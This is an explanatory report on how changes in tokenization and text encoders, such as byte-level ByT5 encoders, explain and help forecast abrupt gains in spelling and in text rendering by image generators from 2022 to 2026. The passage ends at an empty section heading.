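# Forecasting abrupt gains in narrow AI skills from changes in architecture and tokenization

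## What are narrow skills, tokenizers and text encoders?

Artificial intelligence systems have tended to improve gradually when averaged over many tasks, but a few individual abilities have arrived much more suddenly. Image generators went from garbled lettering to legible signs, and language models that miscounted the letters in common words began to count them correctly. Forecasting such gains means saying in advance which ability will improve, why, and when. The design of the systems can offer clues, since developers sometimes change how a model takes in text, and they know about the change before training begins.

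A narrow skill is an ability that one kind of task can test, such as spelling a word. General ability is average performance over many tasks. An abrupt gain is a rise from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at a narrow skill, within one model generation or after one design change.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that a model's overall error in predicting a broad body of text falls predictably as developers add model size, data and computation in the right proportions, yet performance on a specific task can improve abruptly and unpredictably. The paper attributes this to each task being a tiny part of everything the model can output. If spelling questions make up one part in a hundred thousand of the text, a model can go from always wrong to always right on them while its average error barely changes.

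Later measurements support the claim that general capability improves smoothly. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many standard tests into a single scale of general capability. Since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, the best score on that scale has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites one study that predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation. Another study, which extrapolated combined test scores across a tenfold increase in computation, was less accurate, with errors of up to 20 points. Single tasks were often harder to predict than either average.

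The DeepMind document also says that dramatic jumps are rare and that the choice of measure may produce some of them. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-letter word only when every letter is right, and a model gets each letter right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its score is then *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.97, the score jumps from 11 percent to 74 percent. Counting wrong letters instead would show steady progress. The jump is still real for someone who wants a correctly spelled sign, but a forecaster should look at the more gradual measure too.

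### Tokens and the embedding lookup

Most language models receive text as numbers rather than letters. A fixed procedure called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a list called the vocabulary. A typical vocabulary holds between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026).

Developers usually build the list with byte-pair encoding. It starts from a large sample of text and a vocabulary of single bytes (in English, one byte per letter). It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in the sample and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token. Then it counts again and keeps merging until the vocabulary reaches a size that the developer chose (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, *TokSuite*, 2026). For example, "t" and "h" might merge early, and "th" and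 "e" later. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split into several.

Tokenizers save computation because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the model. OpenAI puts the average token at about four bytes, so the same text in single bytes would be about four times as long. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The capital of Spain is Madrid", which takes GPT-4o six predictions in tokens and would take 25 in letters.

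The word "strawberry" is the stock example of tokenization, and how it is split depends on what comes before it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer, cl100k_base, splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives these as the numbers 496, 675 and 15717, according to *Why ChatGPT Can't Count How Many Rs in Strawberry*, a blog post by the software company 16x Prompt. This familiar example is a little misleading because it shows the word on its own. After a space, as is normal in a sentence, the whole word is a single token. After an opening bracket, the first piece is "(str", a different token with a different number. Rabe and colleagues count 22 distinct tokens across the variants of "strawberry" that they list.

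A token's number only identifies its row in the embedding table. The row, called the token's embedding, holds hundreds or thousands of values, which the model uses as the starting point for all further calculation. Training adjusts these values so that tokens used in similar contexts have similar embeddings. The embedding for "berry" therefore becomes more like those for other fruit words. The lookup doesn't use spelling, so the letters "berry" shares with "ferry" don't by themselves make their embeddings similar.

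### Hidden letters and lost letters

It is tempting to say that tokenization throws the letters away. With byte-pair encoding this is false. OpenAI describes the method as "reversible and lossless", and Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, state the condition formally. For a tokenizer that always cuts the same text the same way, write τ for the function that turns text into tokens and κ for the function that turns tokens back into text. Then for every string σ,

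κ(τ(σ)) = σ.

Anyone with the vocabulary list can turn 496, 675, 15717 back into ten letters, but the model's input consists of embeddings and doesn't include that list. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) says that the lookup that produces these embeddings removes "any signal about token-internal composition". The paper calls a model character-aware if it gets a direct signal of the letters inside its tokens, and character-blind if it doesn't. A byte-level model is character-aware because it reads text one byte at a time.

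A character-blind model has to learn as a separate fact that token 15717 is spelled b-e-r-r-y, then learn the spelling again for the capitalized token and the one with a leading space. Rabe and colleagues count 11 versions of "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how separate these facts are. They gave T5, a character-blind text model from Google, extra training on spelled-out words and tested it on words outside the training set. One version of the training could adjust only the output half of the model, and the other could adjust all of it. For rare words, adjusting the whole model raised the largest T5's accuracy from 65 to 90 percent. The tokenizer breaks these words into small pieces that recur in other words, so learning to spell one word helps with others. For the most common words, 87 percent of which are single tokens, accuracy went from 66 to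 68 percent. When a test word is a single token, that token never appears in the spelling training, so the model can't learn its spelling from the other words.

"Separate fact" is somewhat too strong, because ordinary text contains clues about spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained small classifiers to tell from a token's embedding alone whether the token contains a given letter. The classifiers scored 93.7 out of 100 on the embeddings of GPT-J, an open language model, compared with 48 on random embeddings. Some of the clues come from grammar. For example, 85 percent of English adverbs contain a "y", compared with roughly 12 percent of all words. Others come from the tokenizer's inconsistency, since it splits related strings in different places and so exposes different pieces of them.

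Models vary greatly in how well they use these clues. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked models of similar size to spell single tokens of five letters or more. Meta's Llama 3 8B spelled 94 percent of them correctly, and an open model called Amber spelled 59 percent. Even in the models that spelled better, the embeddings did not fully encode the letters after the first one, and later layers of the network had to reconstruct them.

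The difference between hiding information and losing it matters to a forecaster. T5's tokenizer cannot represent curly braces, as Altıntaş and colleagues point out, which makes T5 a poor fit for many programming languages. A model cannot learn to use a symbol that never reaches it, so one could predict with some confidence that the skill will stay poor until somebody changes the tokenizer. Predictions about hidden letters are less certain, because a larger model or better data may make it possible to recover them before anyone changes the tokenizer. *CharBench* (2025), a set of letter-level tests, also disputes that hiding explains the letter-counting failures.

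### From a prompt to a picture

A text-to-image model has its own tokenizer, inside a component called the text encoder. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, looks up their embeddings, and passes them through a network that adjusts each one based on the surrounding words, producing roughly one vector per token. A second network makes the image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, using the encoder's vectors as a guide. To save computation, it usually works on a compressed version of the image, which a third component expands into pixels. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes this three-part design in the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with the same three parts, whose encoder is a large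 language model that also takes images as input.

Developers typically take an encoder already trained for another purpose and leave it unchanged while they train the image network. If the encoder's vectors contain no information about spelling, the image network can learn spelling only from captioned pictures that show the right words. Liu and colleagues directly tested whether a different encoder would have fixed the misspellings of the 2022 generators.

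A more powerful encoder does not automatically help, because the image network may ignore much of what it provides. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) replaced each token's vector with an average of its vectors from unrelated sentences. This removed the prompt's context and kept only each word's identity and position. Three image generators still produced pictures about as good as before. The test left out prompts with misspellings and rare words, on which the generators often failed anyway, so it does not settle anything about letters. Still, it is a reason not to infer a particular gain from an announcement of a "new, larger text encoder".

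### Four sources of a gain

A skill can improve from one model to the next because of changes in scale, representation, training data, or computation at the time of answering.

Scale is the size of the model, its data and its training computation, with the design held fixed. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Google's PaLM model correctly spelled 62 percent of fairly common English words with 8 billion parameters (adjustable values) and 98 percent with 62 billion. Both versions were character-blind.

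A representation change alters how a model's input or output is split up or encoded. Rabe and colleagues added a compact code for each token's first 16 bytes to its embedding, and trained models with and without this addition on the same data in the same order. In their largest pair, accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6 to 27.4 percent, while overall prediction error fell by only about half a percent. This is a small example of a narrow skill improving much more than overall prediction, but the model still failed most of the time, so the gain falls short of abrupt.

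Training data alone can improve a narrow skill such as counting letters. Conde and colleagues kept GPT-4o's tokenizer and trained the model further on a few thousand words labelled with their number of r's. Its failure rate on other words fell from 15.25 to 0.74 percent.

The last source, computation at the time of answering, distinguishes reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. It helps especially with spelling, because once a model has written a word with spaces between the letters, each letter is a separate token and the tokenizer no longer hides the spelling. General scores also gain. Epoch AI finds that models without this feature have improved by only 6 points a year, compared with 14 at the frontier.

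Released products rarely change only one thing. For example, the image generator LongCat-Image uses a tokenizer that splits any text in quotation marks into single characters, and it was also trained on more than 10 million synthetic pictures of text. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) credits both measures with helping, but we cannot tell from the finished model's accuracy how much each contributed.

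The remedy is an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and holds the rest fixed. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizers. But changing the tokenizer also changed the amount of training text, because each model read about 100 billion tokens. That is roughly 100 gigabytes of text with a byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2. As a check, they retrained four of the models on equal amounts of text.

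Outsiders cannot run ablations on commercial models, but they can sometimes rule out a possible cause of a skill gain. Willison (2026) reports an experiment in which seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6, returned identical token counts on all 31 test inputs. The models very likely share a tokenizer, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. If they do, any spelling gain between them has some other cause.

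### What counts as a prediction

Sudden gains are easy to explain afterwards, so a prediction should count only if someone made it before the result and specified the skill, the cause and a date. "Image generators will write legible text by 2025" includes no cause, so it could come true for reasons the forecaster never considered. The date matters because a prediction like "a better tokenizer will fix spelling" can never turn out wrong without one.

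Forecasts get separate scores for direction, size and timing. Suppose someone predicts in January that a letter-level tokenizer will lift a model from 20 to 80 percent on letter counting by December, and such a model reaches 45 percent the following March. The forecast was right about direction but wrong about size and timing. Forecasts can also get direction wrong. Rabe and colleagues altered a model's embeddings, which more than doubled its accuracy at letter counting but left its accuracy at spelling words backwards at exactly zero, so a forecast of gains in both skills would have been wrong about the second. Unlike direction and size, timing depends on when a developer decides that the change is worth its cost.

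## Why did image generators misspell words in 2022, and did a different text encoder fix it?

In 2022 the leading image generators could produce convincing photographs but could not reliably write text in them. OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 that April in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) and listed producing legible text among the model's weaknesses. Given the prompt "A sign that says deep learning", it produced signs with incoherent text.

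OpenAI offered two possible causes for DALL-E 2's misspellings. One is that the model condenses the prompt into a single CLIP embedding, a summary of the intended picture that may not record exact spelling, and then generates the image mainly from that summary. The other is that byte-pair encoding hides the caption's letters from the model, which then has to learn them from training pictures.

Both explanations were conjectures, and they lead to different forecasts. If the summary loses the spelling, a generator that works from the full sequence of token vectors should spell better. If the tokenizer causes the errors, many of them should persist until the generator gets the individual letters as input.

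*Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022) reported that the prompt "An image of the word airplane" often produced pictures of gibberish text. When given this gibberish as a new prompt, DALL-E 2 frequently drew airplanes. The garbled lettering apparently had some connection to the word's meaning, but little to its spelling.

### A better encoder that still had no letters

Google's Imagen followed in May. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) gave its image network the full sequence of vectors from T5-XXL, a frozen text encoder with 4.6 billion parameters, instead of a single summary. Their paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, also introduced DrawBench, a test with about 200 prompts in 11 categories. One category, Text, asks for quoted words on things like storefronts. Human raters see eight pictures from each of two models and choose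 the set that better matches the prompt.

Saharia and colleagues trained two image networks of a billion parameters each, one with T5-XXL and one with CLIP's text encoder. Raters preferred the T5-XXL version in all 11 categories, including Text. But with ordinary photo captions, the two encoders had performed about equally on automatic measures of image quality and how well the image matched the caption, so a forecaster who followed only those measures would have missed the difference.

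Neither T5 nor CLIP's text encoder receives the individual letters in a word, so this gain in writing came without direct information about spelling. The experiment doesn't show which property of T5 was responsible, because T5-XXL is much larger than CLIP's encoder and was trained on text alone, whereas CLIP was trained on captioned images. Raters also judged which image matched the prompt better, so they could prefer a sign with two wrong letters to one with five.

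In November 2022, *eDiff-I* reported a cleaner comparison, using Nvidia's image generator. The developers trained one image network on vectors from both CLIP and T5, randomly withholding one or the other so that the finished network could run on either alone. With CLIP alone, it usually drew the right main object but was weak at composition, counting and writing text. With T5 alone, it was better at composition but worse at details such as dog breeds. The developers judged this from sample pictures and did not measure spelling.

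### Parti and the effect of size

The best evidence from 2022 that scale alone also helped comes from Parti, another Google system. Parti turns a picture into a sequence of image tokens and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts text. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained versions with 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. All four used the same training data mixture, image tokenizer and procedure for picking the best of 16 samples.

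In the published comparisons, the 20-billion-parameter version wrote "Welcome Friends!" and "Very Deep Learning" accurately, and the smaller versions did not. Raters judged that its pictures matched the prompt better than the 3-billion-parameter version's on 62.7 percent of prompts. Writing and symbols were among the areas where they favoured it most.

Average quality improved much less over the same step. The usual measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better). It fell from 14.10 to 10.71 to 8.10 to 7.23 as Parti grew. The last drop was the smallest, but accurate lettering appeared in the examples at that step. This looks like a narrow skill improving faster than the average, but Yu and colleagues gave no spelling rate for any model size, so letter accuracy could have risen steadily through all four models and only become good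 enough for whole phrases in the largest.

The Parti series also doesn't show which part of the system needed to grow, because the text encoder and the part that generates the image both became larger. *eDiff-I* enlarged the image networks without changing the encoders, and in one example a misspelled "eDiffi" on a teddy bear's jersey came out right. A single example is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that some misspellings arise after the text has been encoded.

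Yu and colleagues called text rendering by even the largest Parti model "hit-or-miss". It often got a few characters wrong on simple prompts, and it made more errors as scenes grew more complicated. Sometimes it confused a word with the thing it names. For example, one sample for a prompt requesting a wall with the words "Fly an airplane" on it showed an airplane.

### Testing the encoders without pictures

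None of these systems had a character-aware encoder, so the tokenizer explanation remained untested until December. Liu and colleagues, also at Google, tested it by first measuring how well text encoders preserve spelling and then building image generators around them.

The first stage used a new test, WikiSpell, built from words in Wiktionary. The model receives a word and must write out its letters with spaces between them, and a single wrong letter makes the answer wrong. The words fall into five bands by how often they occur in a large collection of web text, with 1,000 test words in each band.

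The main comparison was between T5 and ByT5, which Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021, *ByT5*) made by adapting mT5, the multilingual version of T5, to read bytes. Both models have an encoder to read text and a decoder to write it. Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the decoder to spell, using words outside the test set. (They report 10,000 training words in one place and 1,000 in another.) Freezing the encoder makes the test relevant to image generation, because an image network also has to work with a frozen encoder's output.

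They tested PaLM, Google's much larger character-blind language model, by a different method, giving it 20 worked examples in its prompt and no extra training. The table gives the percentage of English words that each model spelled correctly.

| Word frequency | T5-XXL | ByT5-Base | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest 1% | 66 | 97 | 84 | 99 | 100 |
| 1–10% | 69 | 97 | 62 | 98 | 99 |
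| 10–20% | 73 | 96 | 70 | 97 | 99 |
| 20–30% | 68 | 96 | 71 | 97 | 99 |
| Rarest 50% | 65 | 97 | 69 | 97 | 99 |

T5-XXL has 11 billion parameters, counting its decoder. ByT5-Base has about a twentieth as many (582 million, by Xue and colleagues' count), but it did far better in every band. Size did help within the T5 family. On the most common words, the four versions scored 14, 12, 50 and 66 percent, from smallest to largest.

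T5 has particular trouble spelling the most common words, even though it has seen them most often. Most of them are single tokens, so spelling practice on other words doesn't help. Training the whole model, including the encoder, therefore improved spelling very little for the most common words but a lot for the rest. With the encoder frozen, as in the table, the rarest words were about as hard as the most common ones, probably because even the pieces they are split into are infrequent.

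This isn't true of all character-blind models. The smallest PaLM did best on the most common words (84 percent) and worst on the next most common band (62 percent). Perhaps web text spells out common words more often, in pronunciation guides or lists of typing errors, and PaLM learned more from this than T5 did. Liu and colleagues mention such sources as possibilities but did not trace where the models' knowledge of spelling came from.

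### The "spelling miracle"

PaLM's near-perfect scores surprised Liu and colleagues, who called the result the "spelling miracle" because the model had learned to spell almost any English word without ever receiving letters. They concluded that this takes more than 100 billion parameters, which would make it impractical for most applications.

The paper's table suggests a figure lower than 100 billion parameters. PaLM with 62 billion parameters already spelled 97 to 99 percent of words correctly in every band, matching ByT5-Base. The 100-billion figure holds only if the standard is roughly 99 percent in every band, and even then it is a guess, because the paper includes no models between 62 and 540 billion parameters. Between 8 and 62 billion parameters, the score on fairly common words rose from 62 to 98 percent, but without results for sizes in between, it is unclear whether the rise was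 gradual or sudden.

T5 and ByT5 were trained on the spelling task, while PaLM was given only 20 examples, so PaLM's scores may understate how well it could have spelled after similar training. If so, the required size would be even smaller. The table is therefore good evidence that PaLM's spelling improved with size, but weaker evidence of exactly how much extra size makes up for a lack of access to letters.

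Increasing model size helped less outside English. Averaged over seven languages, PaLM scored 79 percent with 62 billion parameters and 92 percent with 540 billion. In Thai, the largest version scored only 63 percent, compared with 99 percent for ByT5-Base. Liu and colleagues had trained ByT5 to spell in all seven languages together.

In 2022, developers of image generators thus had two known ways to get an encoder that spelled English well. They could use a character-blind model more than ten times the size of Imagen's already large encoder, or a small model that read bytes. A forecaster who considered only scale would have expected legible text to require much larger encoders.

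### Swapping the encoder in an image generator

An encoder that preserves spelling helps only if the image network can turn the letters into shapes. In the second stage, Liu and colleagues trained five image generators that differed only in their text encoder. Two used T5 encoders, XL (1.2 billion parameters) and XXL (4.6 billion). Two used ByT5 encoders, XL (2.6 billion) and XXL (9 billion). The fifth, a hybrid, joined the output of T5-XXL to that of a small ByT5.

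All five learned from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, for 500,000 training steps. In a random sample of 100 images, about 71 contained writing, and in about 60 the writing corresponded to the caption, which made the collection suitable for studying spelling. Liu and colleagues kept the images whole because the usual central square crop can cut words off. They trained only the first part of an Imagen-style system, which makes 64-by-64-pixel images, because misspellings are visible even at that size.

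The DrawText Spelling test used 500 words, 100 from each WikiSpell band. Each word went into the prompt "A sign with the word '...' written on it", and each model made four pictures per prompt. Google's text-recognition software then read the signs. A picture counted as correct only if the whole word was right, ignoring capitalization.

The character-aware models scored more than 25 percentage points higher than the T5 versions on the most common words and more than 30 points higher on the rarest. The gain held even for ByT5-XL, whose encoder is 43 percent smaller than T5-XXL's.

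Liu and colleagues also report in their conclusion that accuracy rose from 75 to 94 percent on common words and from 47 to 83 percent on rare ones. These figures fit their comparison with a version of Imagen that had received further training on uncropped images. The character-aware models beat that version by more than 15 points on common words and more than 30 on rare ones, although it had trained over six times as long. The 19-point gain on common words is too small to come from the encoder swap, which yielded more than 25 points. Since the character-aware models gained even more over the T5 versions, the T5 versions presumably started below 75 and 47 percent.

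The result on rare words counts as an abrupt gain. Common words also improved a lot, but the longer-trained Imagen already drew most of them correctly.

Because the scoring software made mistakes, Liu and colleagues checked 128 pictures by hand. Every word the software marked correct was correct, but so were 34 percent of the words it marked wrong for ByT5-XXL and 9 percent of those it marked wrong for T5-XXL. They took this to suggest that ByT5-XXL's real advantage may be larger than measured. The gap in percentage points would hardly change, though. Correcting at those rates would add about five points to a T5-XXL model scoring 47 percent and six to a ByT5-XXL model scoring 83 percent, because the weaker model has many more marked errors to correct.

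The ten systems in the test also included DALL-E 2, Parti, the original Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which were all character-blind and all scored below the character-aware models. The systems differ too much in training data and training length to isolate the encoder's effect, but Parti's score shows that 20 billion parameters did not make up for a lack of access to letters at that point.

### Which errors disappeared

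Among the misspelled signs, Liu and colleagues found some kinds of error only in those from the T5 models. These models swapped one plausible word ending for another, turning "inquisitiveness" into "inquisiones". They spelled words by sound, as in "accomidate" and "Torondo". They also added extra letters, as in "debust" for "debut".

The most informative errors involved irregular verbs. On 23 common past-tense forms such as "began", "chose" and "dug", the T5 models wrongly added "-ed" in 11 percent of pictures, producing signs that read "fighted" instead of "fought". The character-aware models never did this. The error makes sense if the encoder passes on the word's meaning and tense and the image network has to guess the letters from those, since a system copying the letters would have no reason to write "fighted".

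The ByT5 models were also more consistent. The T5 models misspelled at least 10 percent of the most common words in all four pictures, while the ByT5 models spelled every one of the most common words correctly in at least one picture. T5-XXL never spelled "exquisite" correctly in 100 attempts. Drawing more samples helps when a model misspells a word occasionally, but not when it lacks the correct spelling.

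Other errors, such as missing, repeated, merged or misshapen letters, appeared with every encoder. Liu and colleagues attributed these to the image network, which has to shape and place the letters even when it receives the right ones. The errors were obvious in longer texts. For a sign reading "Please refrain from arguing with the chimpanzees", the model using ByT5-XXL usually spelled the difficult words correctly but still dropped, repeated or merged letters and whole words.

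The new encoder fixed much of the misspelling, but not every problem with text in images. It supplied the missing spelling information, which left layout as the next bottleneck. A forecast based on the WikiSpell scores alone would have been too optimistic. With ByT5's frozen encoders, accuracy on the rarest words in text was 95 to 99 percent, but the best figure Liu and colleagues reported for rare words in images was 83 percent. The forecast would have been even further off for a full sentence on a poster, where one misplaced letter makes the whole result wrong.

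### The cost, and a cheap way round it

The ByT5 models spelled better but followed prompts less well overall. On DrawBench, raters found the image quality about equal to that of T5-XXL, but they preferred T5-XXL for following the prompt on 60 percent of prompts. The ByT5 models won in the Text category and in counting objects, but lost in nearly all the other categories and did especially badly on colour. They sometimes left out an object, or drew a yellow banana when the prompt asked for a red one.

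Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. They had not adjusted the setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, and byte-level encoders may need a higher value. ByT5 had also been trained on roughly 70 times less English than T5, because only about 6 percent of its training text was English and each training step covered about a quarter as much text.

The hybrid largely avoided the problem. It kept T5-XXL for meaning and added a ByT5 encoder of 220 million parameters for spelling, which made the text encoder 4.8 percent larger. It followed prompts about as well as T5-XXL, with a difference within the margin of error, and kept the large gains in spelling. Liu and colleagues also compared the two on 175 harder prompts, written with a graphic designer, that asked for lettering in unusual materials and styles. Raters preferred the hybrid for image quality, match to the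 prompt and text accuracy.

Developers are more likely to adopt a change that does little harm to other abilities. In early 2022, a forecaster could reasonably have expected product teams to reject byte-level encoders, since most users care more about good pictures than correct spelling. The hybrid made that trade-off a much weaker reason to expect delay.

### Was it really the letters?

The five generators differed only in their encoders, but the encoders differed in more than their access to letters. Xue and colleagues tried to change as little as possible when they turned mT5 into ByT5, but the two models still differ in several ways. ByT5's encoder is three times as deep as its decoder, while mT5's encoder and decoder are equally deep. In training, ByT5 filled in gaps of about 20 bytes, while mT5 filled in gaps of about three tokens. Because ByT5 reads bytes, it also doesn't need a large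 table of token embeddings. In the Base size, such tables take up 66 percent of mT5's parameters and 0.1 percent of ByT5's, and ByT5 uses the freed parameters for a larger network. Compared with the English-only T5, ByT5 also covers more than 100 languages and handles longer sequences.

Liu and colleagues could rule out language coverage as the reason for the difference in spelling on the text-only test, because mT5 and ByT5 learned from the same multilingual collection. The largest mT5 spelled 71 percent of English words correctly, and ByT5-Base spelled 98 percent. If anything, ByT5's extra languages and smaller amount of training text should hurt performance on English signs.

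Encoder size was a more serious worry. ByT5-XXL's encoder has nearly twice as many parameters as T5-XXL's, so comparing the two favours ByT5. But the smaller ByT5-XL also beat T5-XXL, so a bigger encoder is unlikely to explain the gain.

Sequence length is harder to rule out. The image network received up to 256 vectors from ByT5, one for each byte, and up to 64 from T5. With ByT5, it could therefore use a separate vector for each letter as it drew, and the encoder also did more computation on each word. Results from the five generators don't show how much of the benefit came from having the letters and how much came from having a separate vector for each one. Testing an encoder that added spelling to each token's vector without lengthening the sequence would separate the two effects. Rabe and colleagues later made a change of that kind in language models.

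The distinction affects what one should have predicted next. If an image network only needs the spelling to be somewhere in the encoder's output, scaling up a character-blind language model used as the encoder would eventually fix most misspellings on its own. If it needs a vector for every letter, a larger encoder with ordinary tokens would help less than one would expect from its spelling scores.

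The hybrid is the best evidence that access to letters improved spelling. It contains all of T5-XXL and adds only a small second encoder, so neither a loss of English nor a change in the main encoder can explain its gain. Liu and colleagues did not train a comparison hybrid with an equally small character-blind encoder, such as mT5-Small, which would have tested whether any second encoder helps as much. They acknowledged that their image experiments mix several factors because they were limited to ready-made encoders, but they still concluded that access to letters was the main cause. The disappearance of "fighted" and similar errors supports that conclusion, because a bigger or more multilingual encoder would not obviously remove exactly those mistakes.

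Liu and colleagues' result applies most directly to generators with frozen encoders. Parti trained its text encoder together with the rest of the model, so the encoder could in principle learn spelling from pictures, and they left open whether a byte-level encoder would help such a model as much. Other researchers built on the frozen design. *Glyph-ByT5* (2024) describes a version of ByT5 trained further on words paired with pictures of their letters, so that the encoder's output reflects how a word looks as well as how to spell it.

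## What made text in generated images legible between 2023 and 2026?

Between 2023 and 2026, image generators improved much faster at writing text than at following prompts in general. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* gives results for both skills on OneIG-Bench, which scores each out of 1. Stable Diffusion XL (2023) scored 0.029 for text, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) scored 0.629. The score for matching the prompt rose only from 0.688 to 0.809. Between versions 3 and 4, Google's Imagen rose from 0.343 to 0.805 for text, but only from 0.843 to 0.857 for matching the prompt. Gains this large within one or two model generations are abrupt, even though the text score is not simply a percentage of correct words.

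Liu and colleagues made text in generated images more legible in 2022 by using a byte-level encoder, and some developers later adopted this method. Others got comparable results by combining encoders that still read multi-letter tokens with better captions, more pictures of text and larger language models.

### DALL-E 3 and rewritten captions

OpenAI's DALL-E 3 (2023) used a T5 text encoder, which is character-blind. Its best-known change was training on captions written by a model. People who caption pictures tend to name the main subject and leave out the background, the composition and any writing in the picture. If a photograph of a café has the caption "a street at night", the image network can't learn to connect the letters on the café's sign with words in a prompt.

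Better captions don't show the generator how a word is spelled, though. According to *UDiffText* (2023), DALL-E 3's developers pointed out that the model's lettering is unreliable because T5 receives tokens for whole words, which the generator then has to map to letters.

How well DALL-E 3 wrote text depends on the test. *Glyph-ByT5*, a Microsoft-led paper, tested it on 1,000 prompts for posters, cards and similar designs. The model got 23 percent of words right in texts of up to 20 characters and 16 percent in texts of 100 or more. On the text category of TIIF-Bench, a broad test of instruction-following, it scored 67 out of 100 with short prompts, well above the 44 of FLUX.1 [dev], an open generator released a year later. The results of the two tests cannot be compared, because they use different prompts and scoring, and the design test counts a word as wrong if its capitalization is wrong.

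### Stable Diffusion 3 with and without T5

In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues at Stability AI (2024) directly tested how much the T5-XXL text encoder contributed to Stable Diffusion 3. The model used three frozen text encoders, T5-XXL and two from CLIP. During training, the researchers randomly withheld each encoder 46.3 percent of the time so that the finished model could work without any one of them. Human raters then compared its images with and without T5.

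The version without T5 won 50 percent of comparisons on visual appeal, 46 percent on following the prompt and 38 percent on typography. For typography, raters were told to prefer more accurate spelling and ignore everything else. T5 therefore helped most with rendering text, especially longer text. This is consistent with the sample images from Nvidia's 2022 generator.

The 38 percent win rate measures preference, however, and doesn't show how many words either version spelled correctly. The version with CLIP alone still won that often, which suggests that T5 was only part of the reason for the model's better lettering. DeepFloyd-IF, an earlier open generator, also had T5-XXL but got only 18 percent of words right on the shortest texts in the *Glyph-ByT5* test.

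Esser and colleagues had changed several other things. They followed OpenAI in using model-written captions, for half of their training pictures. In a smaller experiment, this mix raised the success rate on GenEval, a test of objects, colours and positions, from 43 to 50 percent. GenEval doesn't test lettering, so this is only indirect evidence that the captions improved it.

They also reduced the detail lost in image compression. The compressed image stores each block of eight by eight pixels as a short list of numbers. Lengthening the list from 4 numbers to 16 raised the similarity between the original and restored images from 0.75 to 0.86, on a standard measure where 1 is a perfect match. A text encoder cannot restore small letters that compression has blurred beyond recognition. Finally, they designed a new image network in which text and image vectors influence each other, and enlarged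 it to 8 billion parameters. The raters' test isolates the effect of T5 on spelling, but not the effects of these other changes.

### Teaching an encoder what letters look like

*Glyph-ByT5* built an encoder for lettering by training ByT5 on up to a million generated pictures of text in about 305 fonts and 100 colours. ByT5 learned to produce vectors for each text that matched the vectors a frozen vision model produced for the picture of that text. To make the encoder sensitive to single letters, the training also required it to tell correct text from near misses, such as "Happy" from "Hdppy".

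They then attached different encoders to Stable Diffusion XL and measured the percentage of words it wrote correctly in designs:

| Text encoders | Up to 20 characters | 100 characters or more |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 22 | 19 |
| CLIP + T5-Large | 48 | 26 |
| CLIP + ByT5-Small | 61 | 42 |
| CLIP + Glyph-ByT5-Small | 93 | 83 |

Replacing T5 with the smaller ByT5 added 12 points on short texts and 16 on long ones, which supports the finding that access to letters helps. Training the same encoder on pictures of letters added 32 points on short texts and 41 on long ones. A forecaster who knew only that the new encoder had access to letters would have predicted a gain but greatly underestimated its size.

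In the same experiments, adding training data improved accuracy more than enlarging the encoder did. An encoder about three times as large raised accuracy on short texts from 85 to 87 percent and left it at about 73 percent on the longest. Ten times as many training pictures raised accuracy from 86 to 94 percent on short texts and from 75 to 90 percent on the longest.

The system had help with layout that most products don't give their generators. The user, or GPT-4 as a planner, specified a box for each piece of text, and inside that box the image network used only the lettering encoder. The team had also trained the system on designs similar to those in the test. The 93 percent result therefore doesn't predict how well an ordinary generator with this encoder would write on a shop sign in a street scene.

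Giving systems access to individual letters also did not fix every error. Ma, Yue and colleagues (2024) found in *CharGen* that earlier specialized systems still repeated, merged and misshaped letters, much like the errors that Liu and colleagues had attributed to the image network. Their system received each character both as text and as a small picture. It wrote 81 percent of English lines perfectly, compared with 72 percent for AnyText, an earlier system that encoded each whole line as one picture.

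The character-aware approach reached products. ByteDance's *Seedream 2.0* (2025) passes the words to be drawn through both a large language model and ByT5, and a small network converts ByT5's vectors to match the language model's. This resembles the hybrid of T5 and ByT5 from a little over two years earlier, in 2022. Seedream 2.0 doesn't need text boxes, because its training captions describe the font, colour, size and position of the writing in words. LongCat-Image, another released model, also has direct access to letters because it splits quoted text into single characters.

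### What a large language model adds

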